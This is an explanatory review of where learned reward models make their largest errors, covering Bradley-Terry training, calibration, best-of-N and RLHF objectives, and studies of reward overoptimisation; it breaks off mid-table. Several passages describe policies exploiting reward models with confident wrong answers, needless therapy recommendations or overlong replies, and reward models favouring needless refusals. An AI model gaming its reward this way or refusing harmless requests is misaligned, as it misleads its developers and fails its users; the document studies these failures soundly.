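# Where in the score range learned reward models make their largest errors

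## How reward models score responses, and what an error at a given score means

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to the output of another AI system, as a substitute for human judgement. People cannot grade every response that a language model produces during training, so developers collect a limited number of human judgements and fit a reward model to them. Reward models are central to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure used to train assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. In RLHF, a training algorithm adjusts a language model, called the policy, so that its responses receive higher scores. Developers also use reward models to choose one of several responses without training the language model further.

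The scores contain errors, and it is unsettled whether the largest ones occur among high-scoring responses, among low-scoring ones, or wherever human judgements were scarce. The question is difficult partly because "high" and "low" can refer to the score that the reward model gives (the proxy score) or to how good the response actually is (its true quality), and a claim that is true for one may not be true for the other.

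### Training from comparisons

The human judgements usually come as comparisons. A labeler reads a prompt and two responses, and picks the better one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Labelers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, and the researchers split each ranking into all its pairs, which gives six pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. Their reward model was a language model with the final layer removed, and it output a single number instead of text.

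A formula from statistics, the Bradley-Terry model, connects these numbers to the labelers' choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Under the formula, two responses with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the probability to 73%, two points to 88%, and five points to more than 99%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the labeler's choice, and the pair pushes its two scores apart in proportion to the probability that the formula gave to the other choice. A pair therefore has almost no influence on training when the model already orders it correctly by five points, but a great deal when the model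 orders it wrongly by the same margin.

Only the difference between the scores appears in the formula, so adding 100 to both changes nothing. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that the constant can even differ between prompts, because each comparison stays within one prompt. The zero point is therefore a convention, and a score of 6 carries no information without something to compare it to. The InstructGPT researchers shifted their scores so that answers written by the labelers averaged zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set zero at the average score of the policy before optimisation. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) makes the scores of all items sum to zero.

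"Low-scoring" therefore has a clear meaning among responses to one prompt, but a much less clear one across prompts. *ResponseRank* (2025) states that comparisons of scores are meaningful only between items, or features of items, connected by similar training comparisons. A neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so in practice its scores for a poem and for an answer to a tax question will not be wholly unrelated, but nothing in the training penalty links them.

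A gap in score measures how reliably people choose one response over the other, not how much better that response is. Wang and colleagues give the example of two responses that beat a reference answer 99% and 99.9% of the time. Their scores differ by 2.3 points, the same gap as between two responses when people choose one over the other 91% of the time. But if the reference answer was already good, a reader might hardly notice the difference between the 99% and 99.9% responses.

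### Accuracy, calibration and magnitude

The most common measure of a reward model is ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which it gives the better response the higher score. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) used it for their benchmark RewardBench, described in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*. Each item consists of a prompt and two responses, one that people have verified as better and one they have verified as worse. Random scoring gets 50%. As Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) stress in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, ranking accuracy depends only on the order of the two scores, not how far apart they are.

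A reward model is well calibrated if the probabilities it predicts match how often people prefer each response. For example, among pairs whose scores differ by one point, people should choose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) checks this by plotting accuracy against the gap in score. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) uses the expected calibration error for rankings, which measures miscalibration as a single number. To compute it, one sorts the predicted probabilities into bins, takes the absolute difference between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by the number of cases in it.

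Error in magnitude is the distance between the score and the true quality, usually squared and averaged. It assumes that true quality exists as a number on the same scale. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, doubt that it has much meaning where people only supply comparisons. Experimenters avoid the problem by replacing the human judges. Gao and colleagues, for example, use a larger "gold" reward model in their place, so that every response has a true score by construction.

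A reward model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Multiplying every score by ten preserves the order of the responses, and therefore the ranking accuracy, but a score gap that used to mean 60% now means 98%, so the model is no longer calibrated. Sriraman and Block use the same rescaling to show that a reward model with no ranking errors can have an arbitrarily large squared error. A model that gives every response the same score is useless for ranking, but it predicts 50% for every pair, which is perfectly calibrated if the pairs come in random order.

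Small errors do not guarantee a good ranking either. Sriraman and Block construct a case in which one response is excellent and all the others differ only slightly in quality. Random noise slightly larger than those differences scrambles the order of the others. If the excellent response turns up 10% of the time, at least a fifth of all pairs are ranked wrongly, even as the noise and the differences shrink together. These errors may not matter, since the scrambled responses are nearly equal in quality.

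All of these figures are averages, which can hide errors in particular parts of the score range. Suppose that, among pairs with a predicted probability of 70%, the higher-scoring response wins 60% of the time when both responses are strong and 80% of the time when both are weak. With equal numbers of each, the overall rate is 70%, so the reward model passes the test even though it is overconfident about strong pairs and underconfident about weak ones.

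### Two axes and seven responses

Each response can be placed on two axes, proxy score and true quality. The table does this for seven invented responses to a single prompt. For simplicity, both axes run from 0 to 10 in the same units.

| Response | True quality | Proxy score | Proxy minus true | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | −1 | Fine distinction between strong responses (with B) |
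| B | 8 | 8.5 | +0.5 | Fine distinction between strong responses (with A) |
| C | 2 | 9 | +7 | Exploit |
| D | 1 | 6 | +5 | Missed harm |
| E | 7 | 1 | −6 | False alarm |
| F | 1 | 2 | +1 | Misordering among bad responses (with G) |
| G | 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 | Misordering among bad responses (with F) |

A and B are both good, but the reward model ranks them in the wrong order. C is an exploit, a response of low true quality with one of the highest proxy scores. It could be a long, confident, wrong answer, for example. D is a missed harm, a harmful response that the reward model scores as ordinary or good. E is a false alarm, an acceptable response with a bad score. F and G are both poor, and the reward model ranks them in the wrong order too. The categories can overlap. If D had scored 9.5, it would have been both an exploit and a missed harm.

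RewardBench's safety section tests for both safety errors. In some pairs, a refusal should score higher than dangerous or offensive text, and a reward model that gets the order wrong has missed a harm. In others, the prompt is a harmless question containing alarming words, and a reward model that scores a needless refusal above a proper answer has raised a false alarm.

D is as bad as any response in the table, but its proxy score is in the middle, above three other responses. Someone who inspected only the three lowest-scoring responses would miss it. So the claim that reward models are unreliable about bad responses (C, D, F and G) is different from the claim that their low scores are unreliable (E, F and G). C's error of seven points is evidence both that high scores are untrustworthy and that reward models misjudge bad responses, so two researchers could cite it for conclusions that sound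 opposite.

Two of the 21 possible pairs in the table are ties in true quality. The reward model orders ten of the other 19 correctly, a ranking accuracy of 53%, which is barely better than chance. Seven of the nine mistakes involve C, D or E. The other two are A against B and F against G, pairs that each differ by only one point in true quality. Ranking accuracy counts all mistakes equally, so ranking C above A lowers it as much as ranking B above A, even though C is seven points worse than A and B is only one point worse.

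### Picking the highest score, or weighting the lowest

How much each of these errors matters depends on what one does with the scores. Argmax selection covers any method that moves towards the highest proxy scores. The plainest is best-of-N: sample N responses y₁, …, y_N to a prompt x, and keep

ŷ = argmax over i of r(x, yᵢ)

Given the seven responses in the table, best-of-N returns C, which has a true quality of 2, even though A has a true quality of 9. The errors in D, E, F and G don't affect the result, because C would still win as long as their scores stayed below 9.

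Ordinary reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. In its standard form it maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the first term is the average proxy score of the policy's responses. The second is the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far the trained policy π has moved from the model it started as, π_ref: it is the average, over the trained policy's responses, of the logarithm of the ratio between their new and their old probability. The coefficient β sets the price of moving. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) gives the exact solution, which is to multiply each response's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. If the starting model produced the seven responses equally often and β were 1, the trained policy would produce C 49% of the time, B 30%, A 18% and D between 2 and 3%. E, F and G together would make up less than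 one response in a thousand. A smaller β brings the policy closer to producing C alone. The penalty softens the choice of the highest score but leaves its direction as it was.

There is no law that training has to work this way. Bai and colleagues, who used the reward model's score directly as the training signal, wrote that they had no good reason for it beyond precedent, and suggested in a footnote that penalising bad behaviour more heavily might improve a model's worst outputs. Lower-tail weighting takes up that thought. Its usual tool is conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure that averages only the worst fraction α of outcomes. For a score Z that one wants to be high,

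CVaR_α(Z) = E[Z | Z ≤ q_α(Z)]

where q_α(Z) is the score below which a fraction α of outcomes fall. With α at three-sevenths, and all seven responses equally likely, the tail consists of E, G and F, and CVaR is 1.5. One of the three is a good response. D is outside the tail, and will stay outside for as long as the policy goes on producing the other three. C, the exploit, is further out still.

The tail of low-scoring responses can be defined within each prompt or across prompts, and the lack of a fixed zero in the scores is a problem only for the second method. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the tail separately for each prompt, so adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt doesn't change which policy is best. The algorithm in *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) instead takes the lowest-scoring responses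 from a batch of different prompts, to concentrate training on the most hazardous prompts. But if the reward model was trained only on comparisons, some prompts may fill the tail merely because their scores happen to be lower.

Both kinds of objective use only a small part of the proxy range, so overall accuracy is a poor guide to either. If one response in a thousand is an exploit that outscores everything else, and the reward model makes no other mistakes, its ranking accuracy is 99.8%. Best-of-16 returns an exploit less than 2% of the time, but best-of-1,000 does so 63% of the time. If the only mistakes are instead false alarms, where one response in a hundred is acceptable but receives one of the lowest scores, ranking accuracy is still about 98%, yet at an α of 1% the tail contains only acceptable responses.

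## The case that reward models are least accurate among strong responses

On one common view, reward models can tell a good response from a bad one but not an excellent response from a very good one, so they become less reliable as the policy improves. Bad responses tend to have visible faults, such as ignoring the question, contradicting themselves or stopping halfway, and a reward model can learn to spot these from a modest amount of data. Two strong responses have none of these faults and may differ only in a wrong dosage or a missing step in a proof, which a reward model cannot score correctly without some of the expertise the task required. Examples of excellent responses are also scarce, because a model of ordinary ability seldom writes one for labelers to compare. If this view is right, argmax selection pushes the policy towards the responses that reward models score least accurately.

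### Anthropic's results from 2022

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found a pattern of this kind in two ways. They first looked only at pairs in which both responses had a proxy score above some threshold. Ranking accuracy on the remaining pairs fell as they raised the threshold.

"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" compares three collections of human judgements, each on responses from better models than the last. The first held 44,000 helpfulness comparisons between responses from a language model without any reinforcement learning. The second held 52,000 comparisons between responses picked by best-of-N selection from such a model, usually with N at 16. The third held 22,000 comparisons between responses from policies trained by reinforcement learning, which were replaced about once a week. A reward model trained on all three collections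 reached a ranking accuracy of 74% on test pairs from the first, 70% on the second and 67% on the third. The same reward model ranked all the pairs, so the difference in accuracy must come from the pairs themselves.

The threshold result sorts responses by proxy score, while the collections group them by the model that wrote them. Grouping by model is closer to sorting by true quality, since crowdworkers clearly preferred the later models.

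Bai and colleagues attributed the threshold result to a combination of three causes. Sophisticated responses may take more ability to tell apart. Very good responses were rare in the data, so the reward model had few to learn from. And two high-scoring responses will have scores close together, which makes them harder to order. The first two causes imply that the reward model's errors grow at the top of the range, but close scores would be harder to order even if the errors did not grow.

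Scarcity can't fully explain the reward model's accuracy on the three collections. The second had more helpfulness comparisons than the first, yet the model was less accurate on it. Bai and colleagues still chose a remedy aimed at scarcity, which was to keep collecting fresh comparisons from the latest policy.

### Rubric scores on stronger and weaker pairs

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the accuracy of rubric-based scores separately for strong and weak responses. For each prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote a list of yes-or-no criteria, each weighted from 1 to 3. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, checked each response against every criterion, and the proxy score was the weighted share of criteria that the response met. GPT-4.1 also judged true quality, so a difference in standards between the rubric writer and the judge could not explain the errors.

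The test used 1,000 prompts. The strong pairs came from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and the weak pairs from Qwen3-8B-Base, the version without its later training. GPT-4.1 preferred the base model's response in only 4% to 11% of direct comparisons, depending on the set of prompts, so the two sources do differ in quality.

Zhang and colleagues then tried to improve the rubrics by showing GPT-4.1 two responses to the same prompt, asking what distinguished them, and having it add the distinction to the rubric. In one medical case, two strong responses tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion about urgent imaging, which only one of them met. The "good" responses in the table came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the "great" ones from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last row uses responses from several strong models.

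| Rubric | Accuracy on strong pairs | Accuracy on weak pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| Refined with one pair of good responses | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| Refined with one pair of great responses | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Refined with four pairs of great responses | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Refined with four diverse pairs of great responses | 47.9% | 69.8% |

Zhang and colleagues counted ties as wrong, so an accuracy of 40.3% does not necessarily mean that the rubric ordered pairs worse than chance. A short list of yes-or-no criteria allows only a limited number of scores, and two strong responses may well meet all the criteria. If, for example, 35% of the strong pairs tied and the rubric ordered 62% of the rest correctly, accuracy would be 40.3%. The table combines ties, which give the policy no direction, with reversals, which train it toward the worse response.

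Ties also limit how well the result generalizes to ordinary reward models, which almost never give two responses the same score. The 26-point gap between strong and weak pairs might be much smaller for them. Zhang and colleagues interpret the gap as support for their theorem that errors among the best responses cause most of the harm in training, but the theorem is about how much harm errors cause and doesn't predict where they occur.

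### Equal errors and close pairs

There is a more basic problem with both sets of results. Close pairs are harder to order even if the reward model's errors are the same size everywhere. Suppose that each proxy score equals the true quality plus an independent error, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model orders a pair correctly unless the difference between the two errors outweighs the difference in quality. The difference between two such errors has a standard deviation of √2, so

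ranking accuracy = Φ(gap / √2)

where the gap is the difference in true quality and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. A gap of 2 gives an accuracy of 92%, a gap of 1 gives 76%, and a gap of 0.5 gives 64%. The reward model is equally noisy in all three cases.

This assumption is enough to produce a falling threshold curve like the one Bai and colleagues found. If true quality also has a standard deviation of 1 across responses, ranking accuracy is 75% over random pairs, 67% over pairs in which both proxy scores are above average, and about 59% over pairs in which both are more than two standard deviations above average (roughly the top 2% of responses). Accuracy falls because the responses that pass a higher threshold differ less from one another.

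Their accuracies of 74% and 67% can be read this way too. If one typical gap stands for all the pairs in a collection, the formula gives 74% for a gap of 0.91 and 67% for a gap of 0.62, so the pairs from the later policies would only have to be about a third closer. That is quite plausible, because reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses less varied, as Bai and colleagues noted. Best-of-16 has a similar effect, because the highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution varies only a little over half as much as a single draw. But the figures fit equally well if the gaps stayed the same and the errors grew by 46%, and accuracy alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

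A mistake about a close pair also loses less quality. If errors have a standard deviation of 1, picking the higher-scoring response loses an average of 0.16 points of quality when the quality gap is 2, and 0.18 points when the gap is 0.5. The average loss per choice is almost the same, even though accuracy falls from 92% to 64%.

### Accuracy by strength of preference

The gap in quality between two responses has a large effect on how accurately reward models rank them. Meta trained one reward model for safety and another for helpfulness, and its paper *Llama 2* (2023) breaks down their ranking accuracy by how much better annotators found the preferred response.

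| Annotators' rating of the preferred response | Safety model on safety pairs | Helpfulness model on helpfulness pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3% | 80.7% |
| Better | 76.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 65.7% | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 55.3% | 54.7% |

Accuracy in Meta's table drops by 39 points in one column and 26 in the other as the gap in quality between the two responses narrows, compared with a drop of seven points across Anthropic's three collections. The table sorts pairs by this gap and not by their overall quality, so a pair of excellent responses and a pair of terrible ones can sit in the same row. It therefore shows that the gap could explain the results on strong responses, but not that it does. Contrary to Zhang and colleagues, Meta's researchers also held that accuracy on clearly different responses mattered most for improving the policy.

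*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports a similar drop in a small experiment that didn't select responses for quality. Llama-3.3-70B wrote four responses to each of 24 prompts. GPT-4.1-mini scored them, and the stronger GPT-5.2 provided the reference scores. The correlation between the two models' scores was 0.70 over all the responses but only 0.29 among responses to the same prompt. One model's responses to the same prompt tend to be similar in quality, and that seems to be enough to make them hard to rank, whether they are strong or weak. Ties were also a problem, at a rate of 69%.

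Part of the apparent inaccuracy on close pairs comes from the human labels. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, sorted 512 pairs from Anthropic's published data into fifths by the gap in proxy score, then asked GPT-4 to judge each pair 12 times. In the fifth with the largest gaps, GPT-4 gave the same verdict all 12 times on more than half of the pairs, and its agreement with the original human labels was 83%. In the fifth with the smallest gaps, its verdicts were unanimous on fewer than 40% of the pairs, and its agreement with the labels was lower.

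Wrong labels pull measured accuracy towards 50%. If a reward model picks the better response 90% of the time, the labels are right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the model and the labels will agree on only 66% of pairs. This matters for the Anthropic figures because Bai and colleagues found that their own judgements matched those of their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. They dropped comparisons in which a crowdworker expressed the weakest available preference, which should have removed some of the noisiest pairs. If labelers also find strong responses harder to compare, the labels will be wrong most often on the pairs where the reward model appears least accurate.

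### Studies that sort responses by quality

Few studies sort responses by true quality, and those that do mostly don't control for the quality gap between the responses being compared. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, came close to the necessary comparison. They trained ten reward models on versions of the same data with different shares of the labels flipped, and used each in turn as the true standard for the other nine. They sorted the responses to each prompt by true score, divided them into bins, and built test sets whose better and worse responses came from chosen bins. But they used the bins to find which test sets best predicted a policy's performance after optimisation, and reported those correlations instead of the accuracy in each bin, so their results don't show where accuracy is lowest.

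Machine translation offers a more direct comparison. Researchers in that field train metrics on human ratings to score translations, much as others train reward models to score responses. *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues, 2024) compared such metrics with scores from human experts, who deducted one point for a minor error and five for a major one. For English to German, the paper reports the correlation between metric and expert scores among translations of the same source text, first for translations of all kinds and then only for those without a major error. With equal sample sizes, the correlation fell from 0.46 to 0.20 for COMET, a widely used metric, and from 0.45 to 0.30 for MetricX-23. It also fell for every other metric in the comparison.

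Agrawal and colleagues offered a possible explanation, which is a form of the same objection. Without major errors, human scores fall in a narrow range and many of them tie. A narrower range lowers a correlation even when the errors stay the same size. Under a simple model with constant noise, the correlation's fall from 0.46 to 0.20 would require the spread in true quality to shrink by about 60%. That is plausible, since the selection removes every translation with a five-point deduction.

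For chatbots, the closest evidence comes from comparisons in which both responses are from strong models. In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues collected 16,038 human votes on pairs of responses from 20 leading models of the time. The best automatic judge agreed with the voters 68.6% of the time. Several well-known reward models agreed with them about 60% of the time, roughly the same as a baseline that considered only verbosity. By contrast, the top reward models reach 94% on RewardBench, according to Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues in *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026).

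The apparent steep fall in accuracy at the top may partly reflect other differences between the two tests. RewardBench consists of pairs with a verified better answer, while a vote records one person's preference, and leading models often give answers that are about equally good. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), the paper on the same benchmark, also includes a subset of similar responses. On that subset, the listed reward models' accuracy was within four points of their accuracy on English prompts in general, and one model did slightly better. Similar responses can still differ in quality, so these results don't show how accuracy changes with the size of the quality gap.

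### Evidence that the gap does not explain

The objection doesn't explain some findings, including one in the table from Zhang and colleagues. All five rubrics were tested on the same strong pairs, so the gaps in quality were the same for each. Yet refining the rubric with one pair of great responses raised accuracy on strong pairs by 5.5 points, and refining it with four pairs raised accuracy by 8.9. On weak pairs, the gains were 0.5 and 2.7 points. Some of the original inaccuracy on strong pairs must therefore have come from criteria that the rubric lacked and that better examples could supply. This shows that the weakness on strong pairs is real and can be repaired, but not that it is larger than the weakness on weak pairs. Some of the gain may also come from broken ties. The smaller differences in the table, such as that between 49.2% and 47.9%, could be due to chance, since there were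 only about 1,000 pairs.

The translation results offer similar evidence. Across all translations, GEMBA-MQM, a metric that prompts GPT-4 to list errors, had almost the same correlation with human scores as COMET (0.462 against 0.461). Among high-quality translations, its correlation was 0.37, while COMET's fell to 0.20. Both metrics were tested on the same translations, with the same narrow range of human scores, so COMET must have some additional difficulty with good translations. The difficulty is perhaps with ties in particular, since GEMBA-MQM is one of the few metrics that can rate two translations as equally good.

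Viswanathan and colleagues studied the extreme case, in which the responses are equally good. They asked for the name of a winner at Wimbledon in 2019 and scored six correct answers. Skywork, a well-known reward model, gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Farah's score was lower than the −18.8 given to Jack Sock, who did not win. Any difference between the scores of correct answers here is entirely error, and the closeness of the pair doesn't excuse it.

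To measure this, they define specificity as the share of equally good pairs whose scores differ by no more than some tolerance, and discriminative ability as the share of unequal pairs in which the better response scores higher by more than that tolerance. With a tolerance of three points, Skywork's specificity in the example was 25% and its discriminative ability was 83%. So a reward model can be good at separating right answers from wrong ones and still give the right ones scores that span 18 points.

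That spread need not be wider among good responses than among bad ones. The example has only two wrong answers, 3.1 points apart, which is too few for a comparison. In their mathematical analysis, Viswanathan and colleagues assume that the noise has the same spread at every level of quality, and they derive the problem among equally good responses from that assumption. Their argument therefore supports a weaker claim than the one this section began with. Once the large differences in quality are gone, the remaining differences in scores are mostly noise, which a policy can learn to exploit.

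Other studies hold the quality gap between responses constant by using answers that are either right or wrong. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and then had the same models judge the solutions. They used eight solutions per problem from each model, with four right and four wrong where possible. The judges rejected wrong solutions less often when stronger models had written them. Harder problems don't seem to be the reason, since the rate at which judges caught errors showed no clear trend with difficulty. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports the same pattern for individual steps in difficult mathematics. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all identified errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three, more easily than errors by the other two.

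These judges were language models that gave a verdict, not reward models that gave a score. The larger difficulty is that a wrong solution from a strong model is a bad response that looks good, so its true quality is low. Although the work of strong models was harder to check, Zhou and colleagues found that the judges accepted correct solutions slightly more often when a stronger model had written them.

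### A test with matched gaps

No published study appears to have compared ranking accuracy at different levels of quality while holding constant the quality gap between the paired responses. Such a test would need one set of pairs in which both responses are weak and another in which both are strong, with the same gaps in each set. If the reward model were less accurate on the strong pairs, its errors there would have to be larger, or at least more harmful to the ordering. If it were equally accurate on both sets, the closeness of the responses in quality would explain the earlier results.

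One way to match the gaps is to write answers that differ by a set number of requirements. For *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) wrote answers to ten tasks with five requirements each. Each better answer met all the requirements of the one below it and at least one more, so pairs could differ by one to five requirements. At a difference of one, three language-model judges picked the better answer 61%, 100% and 94% of the time, with ties counted as misses. At a difference of five, all three were always right. They tested sensitivity to the size of the gap, but the same answers could be used for a matched test, which would compare accuracy when the two answers meet one and two requirements with accuracy when they meet four and five. The gaps might still be unequal, because the fifth requirement may add less to the quality of an answer than the second.

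The alternative is to match weak and strong pairs by how people vote, for example by choosing pairs in which 70% of a large panel prefer the better response. That would equalise both the noise in the labels and the gap between responses, at least on the scale that reward models learn, but it would be expensive. Distinguishing 75% accuracy from 70% with reasonable reliability takes about 1,250 pairs in each set. By Lin and colleagues' calculations, establishing a 70% preference to within ten points takes between 28 and 81 votes per pair, depending on the desired confidence. Even at 28 votes per pair, the two sets would need 70,000 votes, more than half the number of helpfulness comparisons in the three Anthropic collections combined.

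Either version would also have to control for training data. If the reward model was trained on many weak responses and few strong ones, its lower accuracy on the strong set could be due to the shortage of strong examples rather than to strong responses being harder to judge. The cleanest design would be to train it on equal numbers of both.

Replacing the human panel with a stronger reward model, like the "gold" model of Gao and colleagues, would make the test far cheaper and let researchers match as many pairs as they like. But the stronger model may also fail to identify excellent responses. If both models missed the same subtle flaws in strong responses, their scores would agree, and the reward model would appear accurate where it is not.

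## The case that the largest errors are poor responses with top scores

A second common view is that reward models make their largest errors when they give bad responses some of the highest scores. Response C in the table of seven is an exploit of this kind. Ranking a very good response above an excellent one is a much smaller mistake, since either would serve the user well.

This view is about the size of individual errors, so ranking accuracy is not a test of it. For example, a reward model could order strong responses at random without overrating any poor ones.

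### Gold scores that fall as proxy scores rise

In 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI showed that optimising for a proxy score for long enough can make responses worse. In place of human judges, they used a "gold" model with 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The researchers trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimised a policy against each by best-of-N or reinforcement learning. The gold model then scored the resulting responses.

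The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-N

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

The coefficients α and β depend on the reward model. Roughly, α determines how fast the gold score rises at first, and β determines how strongly errors pull it down later. Under best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data with N up to 1,000, and it held when they tested it with N up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons both led to higher gold scores and a weaker decline.

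The decline matters because the previous section's model of constant, normally distributed noise cannot produce it. If true quality is normally distributed too, the average true quality of responses with a given proxy score is

overall average quality + (proxy score − average proxy score) × V_q / (V_q + V_e)

where V_q is the variance of true quality and V_e the variance of the errors. If the two variances are equal, half of every gain in proxy score is real. Some of the selection goes to waste on noise, but a higher score still means a better response on average, however high the score. A falling gold score requires something else, either errors more extreme than a normal distribution allows or errors that depend on what the response is like.

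Gao and colleagues favoured the second explanation. Optimisation produces responses unlike those in the training data, where the patterns the reward model learned no longer hold. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, the reward model may keep rewarding length when it no longer helps. In other experiments, they had seen policies write very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

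The result is less direct evidence for exploits than it looks. The formulas describe only the average, which could fall because of a few terrible responses or many slightly worse ones. The gold model is also a reward model from the same family as the ones it is used to test. If both overrate the same bad response, its gold score stays high, and the experiment misses the kind of exploit that would be hardest to notice elsewhere.

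Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran a similar experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, sampling 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts. They measured how the highest gold score that best-of-N could reach depended on M, the number of comparisons used in training. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, this maximum grew roughly in line with √(log M), so each tenfold increase in data added a little less than the one before. They argue that M comparisons carry information about at most 2M responses, and that the best of n draws from a normal distribution lies only about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average. Beyond that point, the reward model has no information for finding better responses. This explains why the gold score stops rising but not why it would fall, which requires the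 reward model to score worse responses higher than better ones.

### Confident mistakes and held-out scores

Bai and colleagues looked at individual mistakes. They tested their reward model on a set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and it chose correctly 86% of the time. In three comparisons, however, it was confidently wrong. Each time, one response admitted ignorance and the other gave a thorough, polished answer that contained misleading information. In the worst case, a user asked how US presidential elections work. The better response apologised for not knowing and suggested a web search. The worse one explained the Electoral College fluently, but gave the total number of electors as 270 and the number needed to win as 250. (The real figures are 538 and 270.)

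The example shows what an exploit can look like, but not how often a policy would write one. Anthropic researchers wrote the inaccurate answer themselves, while the reward model had trained only on text from language models. Bai and colleagues suggested this difference as a reason the reward model failed.

The reward model also may not have been at fault. The researchers did not expect their crowdworkers to check many facts, and the crowdworkers often preferred responses with broken web links. They might well have chosen the inaccurate answer too, in which case the reward model correctly predicted a mistaken human judgement. The gap in true quality may not be large either, because someone who knows nothing about the Electoral College might learn more from the flawed explanation than from the apology.

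Bai and colleagues also split their comparisons into halves, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained a policy on the scores of one model while monitoring it with the other. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the scores from the model used for training were higher. The excess must come from errors specific to that model, which the policy had learned to exploit. Larger reward models were more robust. As Bai and colleagues acknowledged, the two models may also share errors, which this method cannot detect, so the gap between their scores is probably an underestimate of the error.

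Some exploits from the same project were easy to recognise. At an earlier stage, many policies recommended therapy and professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. These responses were of little use, but the policies' harmlessness scores were close to the highest in the training data.

### Wrong answers at the top of the score range

Mathematics and programming allow a more systematic test, because each answer is either correct or not. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) uses a dataset of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 answers for each pair. It scores these answers with six reward models that rank near the top of RewardBench 2.

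Best-of-N returns a correct answer only if the highest-scoring correct answer outscores the highest-scoring wrong one. With few samples, the outcome depends mostly on whether correct or wrong answers typically score higher. If a share p of answers is correct, and a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one with probability a, then going from one sample to two changes accuracy by p(1 − p)(2a − 1). Best-of-2 therefore improves accuracy whenever a is above one half.

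With many samples, the spread of the scores takes over. The highest of n draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ lies near μ + σ√(2 log n). A wider spread makes this maximum grow faster, so wrong answers can start from a lower mean and still overtake. With c for correct answers and w for wrong ones, the two maxima meet when

μc + σc√(2 log n) = μw + σw√(2 log n)

Moving the means to one side and the spreads to the other gives √(2 log n) = (μc − μw)/(σw − σc), and therefore

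n* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²))

Suppose correct answers score one point higher on average than wrong ones, and their scores have a spread of 1, compared with 1.3 for wrong answers. The turnover then comes at n* = exp(1/0.18), or about 260 samples. This result is very sensitive to the spreads. If the wrong answers had a spread of 1.5, the turnover would come at about 7 samples, and with a spread of 1.2 it would come at about 270,000.

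Yano and colleagues present n* as a first approximation to where the maxima cross, not as the exact number of samples at which accuracy peaks. The difference can be large. In the example with spreads of 1 and 1.3, if half the answers are correct, accuracy rises from 50% with one sample to a peak of about 71% somewhere between 10 and 20 samples. It falls to 64% by 260 samples and drops below 50% at around 3,500.

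The real scores often fit this pattern. The table gives the figures for Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to MATH, a set of competition problems. The standard deviations, which the formula needs, are calculated from the variances that Yano and colleagues report. The last column gives the formula's output.

| Reward model | Mean, correct | Mean, wrong | Spread, correct | Spread, wrong | Rough turnover |
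|---|---|---|---|---|---|
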